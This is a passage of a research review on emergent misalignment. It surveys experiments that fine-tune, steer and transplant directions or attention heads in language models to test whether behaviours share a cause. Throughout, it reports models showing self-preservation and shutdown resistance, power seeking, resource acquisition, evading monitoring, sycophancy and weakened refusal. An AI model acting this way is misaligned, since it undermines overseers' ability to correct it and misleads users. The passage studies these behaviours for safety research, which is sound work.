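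They then let each copy write freely while replacing the outputs of its five selected heads with those the original model would have computed from the same text. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| | Medical copy | Financial copy | Sports copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

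The answers stayed as coherent as before, so the drop in misalignment doesn't come from breaking the model. In the medical copy, more than half of the misalignment remained, and the advantage over random heads could be as small as 1.7 percentage points. All of these figures come from 16 answers to each of nine prompts. The test also doesn't isolate the shared heads, because two of the five heads differed from copy to copy.

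For the exchange between copies, Haseeb and Tahir used only the three shared heads. They gave each copy a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer to the same prompt, and computed $S$, the average log probability per token of the first minus that of the second. The share of the heads' effect that a donor copy restores is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{donor heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}.$$

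In the financial copy, $S$ averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical copy's heads, so the medical copy's heads restored a little over half of the effect. Calculated for each prompt and then averaged, the restored fraction was 0.59, the lowest of the six exchanges. The highest was 1.19.

This is the most direct evidence that parts from different copies can serve the same function. But it covers only preferences between fixed answers to the same nine prompts, and nobody has shown that donated heads make a copy write misaligned answers. The heads also account for only part of the change. In a separate check on ten prompts, setting the five selected heads to zero reversed 23% to 50% of the increase in preference for misaligned answers that fine-tuning had caused.

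### Transplanting a direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a direction from one copy could cause misalignment in another. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, computed a persona direction from the misaligned and aligned answers, and added it to a model that shared only pretraining with the source. Across three training runs, the recipient models gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time with this direction, compared with about 1.1% with random directions of the same length.

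The effect is small, but insecure code had made only 3.4% of the source instruction-tuned model's answers misaligned. In the largest transplant test, the rate was 3.55% with the persona direction and 0.90% with a random one, and the misaligned answers were spread over all eight test questions. A fourth training run produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to compute a direction, so the average covers only runs in which the training had worked. The effect also depended on the recipient model. In a later test with adjusted strengths, the base model produced misaligned answers, but two instruction-tuned models resisted the injection.

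Drake and Eberstadt ran the removal test on a copy trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing this copy's own direction in a band of layers lowered the rate to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the insecure-code copy's direction did not lower it. So the code copy's direction could cause some misalignment in a fresh model, but the medical copy's misalignment did not depend on it.

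Copies trained on the same data may also differ in whether they use the persona direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code using LoRA with rank 1, the lowest possible, 10.4% of answers were misaligned and the activations moved toward the persona direction. At rank 64, 1.3% of answers were misaligned. When training could change every weight, the rate was about 0.3% and the activations moved slightly away from the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with few trainable parameters fits the insecure code by strengthening a persona it already has, while a model with more learns the narrow skill itself.

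However, training every weight on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. In a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt steered activations away from the persona direction throughout this training. This raised misalignment after training from the usual 24% to 50%, while steering along random directions didn't raise it. They think the training compensated for the steering by relying on the persona more. A component's effect on a finished copy therefore doesn't predict the effect of suppressing it during training.

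### When a direction from another copy makes things worse

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li and colleagues, reports the clearest case of an intervention failing to transfer between copies. They fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the code copy's direction raised it to 15.28%.

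They suspected that the format of the training data mattered, because the medical, financial and sports datasets contain requests for advice, while the insecure-code dataset contains programming tasks. They rewrote the medical advice as functions for the model to complete, and the insecure code as answers to people asking for help. For the same content, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also compared directions from copies trained on different data, including a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says it enjoys out-of-tune recorder solos.

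| Model | Training data of the two copies | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction learned from medical content was closer to one learned from odd musical preferences than to one learned from the same medical content in another format. So part of what earlier studies found in common among copies may be the style of a conversation in which someone asks for advice.

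The transfer may have failed because Li and colleagues estimated the code copy's direction badly. Training on insecure code often produces few misaligned answers, and an average over few examples is noisy. They don't report removing the code direction from the code copy, which would have shown whether it worked there. But a noisy estimate is a poor explanation for the similar failure in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. When they randomly split the answers used to estimate each direction in half, the estimates from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98. Code directions from separate training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, but only 0.18 to 0.30 with the medical direction. Their code direction had also caused misalignment in the transplant.

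Differences between models can't directly explain either failure, because in each study the two copies came from the same model family and size. They might explain why Soligo and colleagues succeeded with Qwen2.5 where Li and colleagues failed with Olmo, although the two sets of results mostly agree. Medical and financial directions were similar in Olmo too, and in Qwen the similarity also disappeared when both format and content changed.

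That leaves the training data as the best explanation for the lack of transfer, although Drake and Eberstadt's two copies also differed in training method, LoRA for code and full fine-tuning for medical advice. The difference in data does not explain why removing the code direction tripled the misalignment. With a cosine of −0.04, the removal should have taken away only about 0.2% of the activity along the medical copy's own direction and changed little. The code direction may include something that limits the medical copy's misalignment. Alternatively, zero may have been an unusual value for that copy. If its activity along the code direction is normally −10, setting it to zero has the same effect as steering by +10. Li and colleagues did not include a random direction in this comparison, so some of the increase might come simply from disturbing the model.

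Even if copies trained on different data have different causes, each copy could still have a single cause behind all its behaviors. The medical copy could have one variable behind its deception, hostility and dangerous advice, while the code copy has another variable behind the same behaviors. The latent-cause account would then hold within each copy, and "emergent misalignment" would be a name for several traits. This is compatible with the differing mixtures of behaviors that Domingues and colleagues found across datasets. It is also compatible with a result of theirs that suggests convergence. The five copies with misalignment rates of 45% to 48% on the standard questions had similar mixtures, although strongly misaligned copies also have less room to differ.

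Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data, using the original model's activations before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. In a related comparison, models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. The pattern in the fine-tuned models could come from a variable that the copy activates more strongly in contexts resembling its training data, but not from one that training had raised equally everywhere.

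### Common ancestry

Every successful exchange so far involved copies of one model or close relatives. Such copies inherit the same weights, so they may share a component for reasons unrelated to a common cause of misbehavior.

All three accounts can explain why the copies rely on the same component. On the latent-cause account, the original model already had the variable, and fine-tuning increased it in each copy. On the network account, the original model already had the couplings, so strengthening any one behavior triggered the same others through the same couplings. On the separate-causes account, the copies might share a general-purpose part, such as attention heads that set the tone of advice, which training on any bad advice would alter. Because the three copies come from the same original model, their agreement is also closer to one observation of that model than to three independent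 observations.

Separately fine-tuned copies of one model might share a misalignment direction because they inherit the same layers. Soligo and colleagues found, and Nadaf also reports, that in a copy trained with rank-1 LoRA, the single direction along which the added matrix writes had a cosine of just 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from the matrix's output lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Most of the shared direction therefore seems to arise as later layers process the change, and these inherited layers could turn different changes into similar activity.

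Controls with the same ancestor can rule out the simplest versions of this explanation. Nadaf's random LoRA matrices did this, and a copy that Haseeb and Tahir trained on good medical advice did so to a lesser extent. Replacing the five heads selected in the medical copy barely changed the good-advice copy's preference for misaligned answers, from −0.151 to −0.147, so learning to give medical advice was evidently not enough to give those heads their effect. These controls make it likely that the shared parts are related to bad advice, but they don't show which of the three accounts is right.

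The copies' shared ancestry makes transfer between them easier, so failures are more informative than successes. If one variable in the original model drove all broad misalignment, it should have transferred between the medical and code copies. The results so far fit a component shared among copies trained on bad advice better than one shared by all misaligned copies.

Models with different ancestors would be a stronger test of whether a component is shared, but researchers can't directly move activations between them. The 17th number in one model's activation vector has no particular relation to the 17th in another's, even if both models have the same design. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) showed this problem in small Pythia models trained from different random starting weights. Steering vectors from one model, applied unchanged to the others, disturbed their outputs more than those of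 the source model.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on insecure code and learned a linear map between the activations of each pair. Syed then counted how many of 115 answers to non-programming questions contained code or references to insecure programming. Removing a model's own direction lowered the count by 21 to 51, and in three of the four models, removing random directions lowered it much less. Removing directions mapped from other families lowered it by as much as 46, but random or perpendicular directions worked about as well. The mapped directions therefore gave no evidence of a component common to the families. The result is limited because unwanted code is a side effect of this training, not misalignment itself, and because the linear maps might have lost whatever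 the models had in common.

Another way to compare families is to give every model the same prompts and describe each direction by its relation to that model's activations on them. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses such descriptions to rebuild a behavioral direction in a model without using examples of the behavior from that model. This method could test whether misaligned copies from several families share a component, without relying on common ancestry.

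Related research suggests that a trait passes between models much more readily when they share ancestry, though shared ancestry isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teacher models to favor a particular animal, then trained student models on number sequences the teachers generated. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had the same starting weights but had seen the pretraining data in different orders, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the preference still passed in 19% of runs, more often than expected by chance, but the median increase was only 0.8 points.

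## Does changing one behavior change the others?

In the last two sections, researchers mostly changed a shared component and measured the behaviors. They can also change one behavior and measure the others. This experiment separates the latent-cause and network accounts most directly, because only the network account predicts that the other behaviors will change too.

### Steering one kind of sycophancy at a time

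Sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, covers several behaviors that researchers can score separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviors. Suppose a model reliably answers 6 when asked neutrally what 18 − 12 is. Agreeing with a user who says 5 is sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. Calling the user brilliant in either case counts as praise.

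Vennemeyer and colleagues found a direction for each behavior by difference in means, then steered with it at one layer at a time. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the steered behavior and for the other behavior that changed most.

| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
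| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures for the two kinds of agreement are weaker evidence than they look, because a single variable controlling all agreement could have produced them. Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions the model could answer, so the model accepted every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones before steering. They then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Raising a shared variable could not have increased genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum, and lowering it could not have reduced sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

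A harder test mostly resolves this objection. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B accepted misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of answers and correctly accepted a true claim (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Steering toward genuine agreement raised that rate to 9.1%, so it had room to rise, while sycophantic agreement rose only to 50.7%. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raised that rate to 52.7%, while genuine agreement rose only to 6.3%. On the log-odds scale, the untargeted behavior changed roughly 10 to 15% as much as the targeted one.

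The separation was less clear in conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation, respectively.

These results are evidence against strong couplings between the three behaviors within a forward pass. They largely don't test whether one behavior affects another through the text the model writes, at least for praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with a single adjective, so it never wrote a flattering paragraph that could have influenced whether it then agreed.

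A latent cause also remains possible, because the model might form a general inclination to agree and only later distinguish true claims from false ones. The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which fell to 0.07 by layer 25.

Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute this to examples that mix agreement with praise, which produce a direction that overlaps with both.

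### Checking that a direction captures the behavior

If pushing along a direction leaves the other behaviors unchanged, that means little unless the direction captures the behavior it is named after. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, give an example of how easily a direction can fail to do so. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answer trivia questions, then challenged each answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama did so 43.1% of the time.

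Aamir and Adil looked for a direction that separated the cases where a model gave in from those where it held firm, using activations from just before the second answer. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random case of giving in lies further along the direction than a random case of holding firm. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the score was 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But a difference in means can separate almost any two groups when there are so few cases and each activation has 1,536 numbers.

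They therefore tested each direction on questions they had not used to compute it, with a pass mark of 0.70 set in advance. They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to see what score meaningless labels produce. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that had to exist, one for whether the prompt contained a challenge. The control scored a perfect 1.0 in both models. The capitulation direction scored 0.58 in Qwen, barely above the threshold from shuffled labels, and 0.55 in Llama, below it.

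Since neither direction passed, Aamir and Adil did not steer with them. If someone had steered with the pilot direction and found no change in flattery, the result would have looked like evidence that the behaviors are separate. The failure applies only to single directions at one position in two very small models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering the outputs of attention heads worked better than steering the residual stream, so the signal may have been elsewhere.

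Successfully steering a behavior with a direction doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding random perpendicular directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effects. Many different vectors can therefore steer a behavior about equally well, and they may differ in what else they change.

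The steered model also has to keep giving usable answers. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, one steering method raised the share of neurotic choices from 21% to 93%, but only 14% of the answers were valid. Steering a single SAE feature raised the share to 44%, with 96% of answers valid. Any spillover measured with the first method would be based on only the few valid answers.

### Spillover between personality traits and safety behaviors

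Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 13 models toward and away from each of the Big Five traits and scored all five traits at ten steering strengths. In 56% of cases, an untargeted trait rose or fell roughly linearly as the steering grew stronger.

They summarize this spillover as "leakage", which they describe as how far other traits move per unit of movement in the target. Leakage was 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. But their formula averages correlations, which don't measure how far traits move. If steering raises openness from 1 to 5 and neuroticism rises proportionally from 3.0 to 3.1, the correlation is 1, although neuroticism moved only a fortieth as far.

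Blas and colleagues also kept only the trends in which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variance. Any two trends that pass this filter must have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The average correlation can fall below that only if steering toward a trait and steering away from it give correlations of opposite sign that partly cancel. Leakage therefore doesn't measure how far the other traits moved.

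The signs of the correlations are more informative. Psychologists group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism under a broader human trait called stability. If one variable drove all three in language models, steering toward conscientiousness should raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism. The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness had the expected sign in 10 of the 13 models, but the correlation between neuroticism and conscientiousness had it in only one.

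Some spillover comes from overlap between directions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the agreeableness and neuroticism directions had a cosine of −0.55, so steering toward one trait partly steers away from the other. Making all five directions perpendicular made steering much weaker, which suggests that the overlapping parts contribute to the effect of steering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that perpendicular directions still interfered with one another. Very few of its examples for warmth and sycophancy were warm but not sycophantic, so the data gave little basis for telling the two traits apart.

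Side effects can also differ between models. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found in *SteeringSafety* that steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. A cause or coupling common to these models should have produced shifts in the same direction.

Researchers can test whether a side effect comes from the behavior or from the vector by altering the vector while preserving its intended effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) did this for several behaviors. Steering Qwen2.5-7B toward sycophancy, short-term reward or even concise answers made it easier to trick into complying with harmful requests. An adjusted version of each vector preserved or strengthened the intended effect but made the model harder to trick than the original vector did, and often harder than without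 steering. If sycophancy itself weakened refusal, an equally sycophantic model should still have been easier to trick. However, the adjustment might separately push the model toward refusing, which would hide a real effect of sycophancy on refusal.

In one experiment, an intervention appeared to change another behavior more than the one it targeted. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on hallucinated answers while adding a hallucination direction, a technique meant to keep the trait out of the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score remained at 77%.

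But the training examples had probably weakened refusal. Without steering, the same model complied with 72% of harmful requests after training on hallucinated answers and 20% after training on sycophantic ones. Steering with the direction may have prevented some of the damage from the examples, rather than restoring refusal by reducing hallucination.

### What the pattern of spillover should look like

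With enough behaviors, researchers can compare the whole pattern of spillover with what each account predicts. They can arrange the results in a matrix with a row for each trained behavior and a column for each measured behavior. The entry $S(A \to B)$ is the change in behavior $B$ after training on $A$.

If training on $A$ changes a single latent variable by $\beta_A$, and $B$ has a loading of $\alpha_B$, then

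$$S(A \to B) = \beta_A\,\alpha_B.$$

The rows are therefore proportional, so the matrix has rank one. Training on one behavior might move the latent variable further than training on another, but the other behaviors always change in the same ratios.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove a general version of this result in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*. If a treatment affects a set of measurements only through one latent variable, its effects on the measurements must be proportional to their loadings on that variable. The paper's test doesn't require knowing the loadings, as long as there are at least three conditions to compare.

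The diagonal of a spillover matrix needs an exception, because training a model to seek power may also change power seeking directly. Without the diagonal, the prediction for any four different behaviors is

$$S(A \to C)\,S(B \to D) = S(A \to D)\,S(B \to C).$$

This is Spearman's tetrad again, with effects instead of correlations. The table applies it to the running example, using the earlier loadings for the latent cause. In the network, each behavior passes half of its change to the next, in the order power seeking, resource acquisition, shutdown resistance and evading monitoring.

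| Account | Behavior trained | Change in resource acquisition | Change in evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent cause | Power seeking | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Latent cause | Shutdown resistance | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Network | Power seeking | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Network | Shutdown resistance | 0 | 0.50 |

The two products are equal for the latent cause (0.80 × 0.30 and 0.60 × 0.40 are both 0.24) but not for the network (0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, and 0.125 × 0 is zero). Some networks also pass the test, however. If all the behaviors are equally coupled to one another, a push on any of them spreads equally to the rest, so the rows are proportional. A network with a hub also has proportional rows.

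Failing the test doesn't establish a network either. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a five-item life satisfaction scale that appears to measure a single factor. Among about 12,000 people, agreement with four of the items predicted a lower risk of death over four years, but agreement with the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," did not. The test strongly rejected a single causal variable behind the scale. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that this result could be due to several latent variables, direct effects of individual items, or a mixture of the two.

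### Twenty-four traits in three models

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured a spillover matrix for 24 traits, including power seeking, narcissism, cooperation and caring about the user. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before later training) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

They raised each trait in up to four ways:

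- A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the trait.
- Eight example answers in the prompt demonstrated it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 such answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers according to how strongly they showed the trait.

Another model judged every answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted each score $s$ to log odds, which stretches differences near the ends of the scale, and defined spillover as

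$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar{\ell}_B^{\text{ after}} - \bar{\ell}_B^{\text{ before}}}{\sigma_B}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s + 0.5}{101}.$$

The bars denote averages over at least 100 test questions, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of $\ell$ for trait $B$ across questions and versions of the model. For example, if every answer rises from 50 to 73, $\ell$ rises by 0.98. If $\sigma_B$ is 2, the spillover is 0.49.

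Among runs that raised their target trait by at least 0.2, the average size of the change in other traits was about a quarter of the change in the target, with a median ratio of 0.27. In these runs, stronger changes in the target came with more spillover. The ratio was similar for every method, between 0.20 and 0.31.

This figure includes changes unrelated to the target. Hunter and colleagues averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs, so random variation raises the average instead of canceling out. They also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

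Next, they ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating the altered versions of each model as a population, as psychologists treat people. Three factors accounted for about half the variance and were nearly the same in all three models. One combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk taking, power seeking and sycophancy. Another contrasted agreeableness and caring about the user with punitiveness and spite. The last combined honesty, humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

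If a single latent variable carried all the spillover, one factor should have been enough, but the number of factors depended on the data. The runs that raised a trait by supervised fine-tuning supported only one or two factors, and there were only 14 to 18 of these runs per model. A single cause was unlikely for traits as varied as narcissism and caring about animals, so the three traits from the running example are a fairer test.

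### Power seeking, resource acquisition and self-preservation

A general appetite for control should drive power seeking, resource acquisition and self-preservation, which is the closest of the 24 traits to shutdown resistance. But these three traits did not form one factor in Hunter and colleagues' results. Power seeking had a loading of 0.81 and resource acquisition 0.51 on the factor that included narcissism and claims of superintelligence. Self-preservation had an average loading between -0.07 and 0.07 on each of the three factors.

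The shared factor alone implies a correlation of 0.41 between power seeking and resource acquisition, but almost none between either of them and self-preservation. The factor looks more like grandiosity than an appetite for control, since narcissism, claims of superintelligence and risk taking all had higher loadings than power seeking. Petrova and Burden likewise detected no correlation between power seeking and self-preservation across released models.

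This is evidence against a single drive causing all three traits, and against strong couplings from power seeking or resource acquisition to self-preservation. Such couplings should have made copies trained to seek power or resources more self-preserving. But the loadings are averages over three models whose results for self-preservation differed, so a link in one model might not show up in the average.

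The tests could also have missed some couplings, because Hunter and colleagues scored only single answers of at most 512 tokens. A model that answers one question has nothing to lose from a shutdown, so a coupling that depends on having more to lose might appear only in long tasks where the model actually acquires servers.

### Why asymmetry refutes neither account

Spillover often differed by direction. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training it to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Hunter and colleagues tested how well the effect of trait $B$ on trait $A$ predicted the effect of $A$ on $B$ across all the traits. The rank correlation was 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

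A single latent variable can produce asymmetric spillover between two behaviors, even with no coupling between them. Spillover is $S(A \to B) = \beta_A\alpha_B$ in one direction and $S(B \to A) = \beta_B\alpha_A$ in the other, where $\beta$ is how much training on a behavior raises the latent variable and $\alpha$ is the behavior's loading on that variable. Suppose the latent variable is an appetite for control, and training on power seeking raises it by 1 while training on shutdown resistance raises it by only 0.2. If the loadings are 0.9 for power seeking and 0.7 for shutdown resistance, training on power seeking raises shutdown resistance by 0.70, but training on shutdown resistance raises power seeking by only 0.18.

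A network doesn't have to produce symmetric effects either. The influence between behaviors might be mostly in one direction, or one training run might change its target behavior more than another run does. Developers could learn more by measuring the internal state of each behavior, so that they could compare the effects of equal changes.

The earlier formula for small training steps may explain why reinforcement learning had more symmetric effects than supervised fine-tuning. If each step raises a behavior's own score, training either of two behaviors changes the other by the same amount. Hunter and colleagues' reinforcement learning came close to this, because they used the trait's score as the reward. Their supervised fine-tuning instead raised the probability of 50 fixed answers, which could also express other traits. This symmetry would come from weights that both behaviors use, so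 it wouldn't favor any of the three accounts.

### Drift that doesn't depend on the target

Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed some traits in the same direction regardless of which trait they trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning on other traits lowered caring about the user by an average of 0.99 and raised claims of sentience by 0.72. They call this average shift drift. Across all three models, it predicted spillover onto a trait with a rank correlation of 0.58, without using information about which trait was trained.

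They also fine-tuned copies on answers designed not to encourage any particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Trait drift in that model also correlated closely with how the model differs from its base version (rank correlation 0.88). Fine-tuning on almost anything may partly undo the training that gave the Assistant its character.

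Drift could easily be mistaken for a latent cause. It adds the same row to the spillover matrix whatever the target, so a matrix made entirely of drift would pass the proportionality test perfectly. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average spillover before their factor analysis to avoid this problem. They did not do so when computing the ratio of 0.27, which therefore overstates how much spillover depends on the target.

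The activations showed a similar pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, in which Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how each copy's average activations shifted. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction common to all the copies. This alone would give the shifts of two otherwise unrelated copies a cosine of about 0.27. After the researchers removed the common direction, the shifts of copies trained on opposite traits were no more opposed than those of random pairs. Copies trained on neutral data are therefore an important control for any claim that a shared direction belongs to a trait.

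### Training examples that carry more than one trait

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that none of their examples expresses a trait in isolation. In an answer where a model seeks power, it might also sound boastful, take risks and disregard the user. Training on such answers is a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it acts on several traits at once, so an increase in narcissism need not come from the increase in power seeking.

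They tried to reduce this problem by scoring every example answer for all the other traits, then rewriting or replacing the questions whose answers differed too much on several of them, but subtler cues could remain. In a separate test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models, none of which had been prompted to display any trait. Llama's traits shifted strongly toward those of Qwen3-8B when it was trained on that model's answers (a correlation of 0.90) and clearly toward those of GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but not reliably toward those of Nemotron.

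A trait's name can be misleading about how training it will affect other behaviors. Training models to cooperate raised compliance with requests to harm or sabotage someone by 0.84, raised punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness by 0.52. Each change is the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. This may be because the examples taught models to go along with whatever the situation required.

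Comparing methods helps to separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the examples. If higher power seeking itself caused the changes in other behaviors, those changes should be similar whichever method researchers used to raise it. The spillover from supervised fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the spillover from reinforcement learning and 0.58 with the spillover from system prompts. The correlation was higher, at 0.71, with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning of other models, which differed in size and training but had learned from the same examples.

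Much of the spillover therefore probably depends on the method and the examples. The agreement with system prompts, which involve no training examples, suggests some of the spillover comes from how the models represent the traits. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right, since the traits group in ways that partly resemble human personality, but that it doesn't explain why the method matters so much.

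The developers could test for couplings more directly by intervening inside the trained copies. In a copy trained to seek power, they could return the internal state for power seeking to its ordinary value and measure narcissism again. If narcissism fell, its increase depended on power seeking. If it stayed high, the training examples probably taught narcissism separately or raised a cause that both traits share.

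### Training on a single claim

Other behaviors can change even when the training target is narrowed to avoid the problem of mixed examples. Hunter and colleagues cite *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026), which found that models induced to claim sentience also make related claims about themselves. In their own experiment, supervised fine-tuning on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average across the three models. This was the largest increase in a concerning trait from any apparently harmless training target. Models trained this way often became more power-seeking too.

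On the latent-cause account, claiming sentience might raise the weight on a character, perhaps a conscious machine from science fiction, who would also want to survive. On the network account, a model that represents itself as sentient has a reason to avoid being shut down, so the claim itself strengthens self-preservation. Or the 50 answers about sentience might have mentioned fears or wishes, in which case the training taught both behaviors at once.

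Researchers could test the last explanation by training one copy of the model on statements that only claim sentience and another on statements that also express a wish to continue existing. If only the second copy became more self-preserving, the wish in the training examples was responsible. If both did, the researchers could suppress the internal state for the sentience claim in the first copy while it answers questions about shutdown. A drop in self-preservation would suggest that this behavior depends on the claim, though they would still need to check that the intervention had not suppressed the whole character.

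## Do the behaviors sustain one another once the push stops?

If behaviors drive one another strongly enough, they should continue after whatever set them off has ended. Researchers can test this in a language model by steering one behavior for a while and then switching the steering off. Lee, Borsboom and colleagues did this in twelve models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They looked for symptoms resembling those of depression and mania, without assuming that a model feels anything.

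### Twelve symptom features

Lee and colleagues chose six symptoms of each disorder, in opposed pairs.

| Dimension | Depression | Mania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Self-view | Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Bias | Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Morality | Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk | Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Aggression | Self-harm | Hostility |

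They left out symptoms that can't apply to a language model, such as disturbed sleep. They also left out apathy, because a lack of emotion is normal for an AI.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may not find a feature for guilt, so Lee and colleagues trained a supervised version on activations averaged over a whole sentence. It reserves one feature for each symptom and adds a penalty when that feature fails to predict whether the sentence expresses the symptom.

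Several language models wrote the training sentences, which expressed a symptom, acknowledged it, analyzed it or denied it. Only sentences that expressed or acknowledged the symptom counted as examples of it, so a feature that merely responded to the word "guilt" would do badly. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then labeled every sentence independently, and Lee and colleagues kept only the labels the two models agreed on. The features classified sentences well, with F1 scores between 0.83 and 1.00 (1 means no misses and no false alarms).

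A sentence such as "I ruined everything because I'm worthless" expresses both guilt and low self-esteem, so both features should respond to it even if neither symptom influences the other. Lee and colleagues also measured each feature by having the model process the finished answer, so the scores may reflect what the answer expresses rather than the internal state that produced it.

### Thirty answers that rebuild one another

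At each step of the task, the model answers 30 questions about itself, five for each dimension, in one sentence each. Two of the five mood questions are directly about depression and mania, and the others are about affect, energy and motivation. The instructions describe the model as an AI agent "capable of subjective experience".

The model answers all 30 questions at each of 50 steps. When it answers a question, its input includes the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous step, in random order. It never sees its previous answer to the same question, so it can't copy that answer.

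Lee and colleagues ran ten trials for each symptom. In each trial, they steered the symptom during the first half, steps 1 to 25, and then stopped. During those steps, they steered only four of the 30 answers. For depressed mood, these were the answers about depressed mood, affect, energy and motivation. Any change in the other 26 answers had to come from the model reading the steered ones.

Lee and colleagues also added three warm-up steps before step 1 to make spread more likely. In these steps, the model answered only the four steered questions, so its first answers to the other 26 followed a history made up entirely of steered answers.

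Activation spread from the steered symptom to others within a depression group and a mania group, and it persisted. Lee and colleagues later used the answers from step 50, which came 25 steps after the steering ended, as examples of several symptoms being active together.

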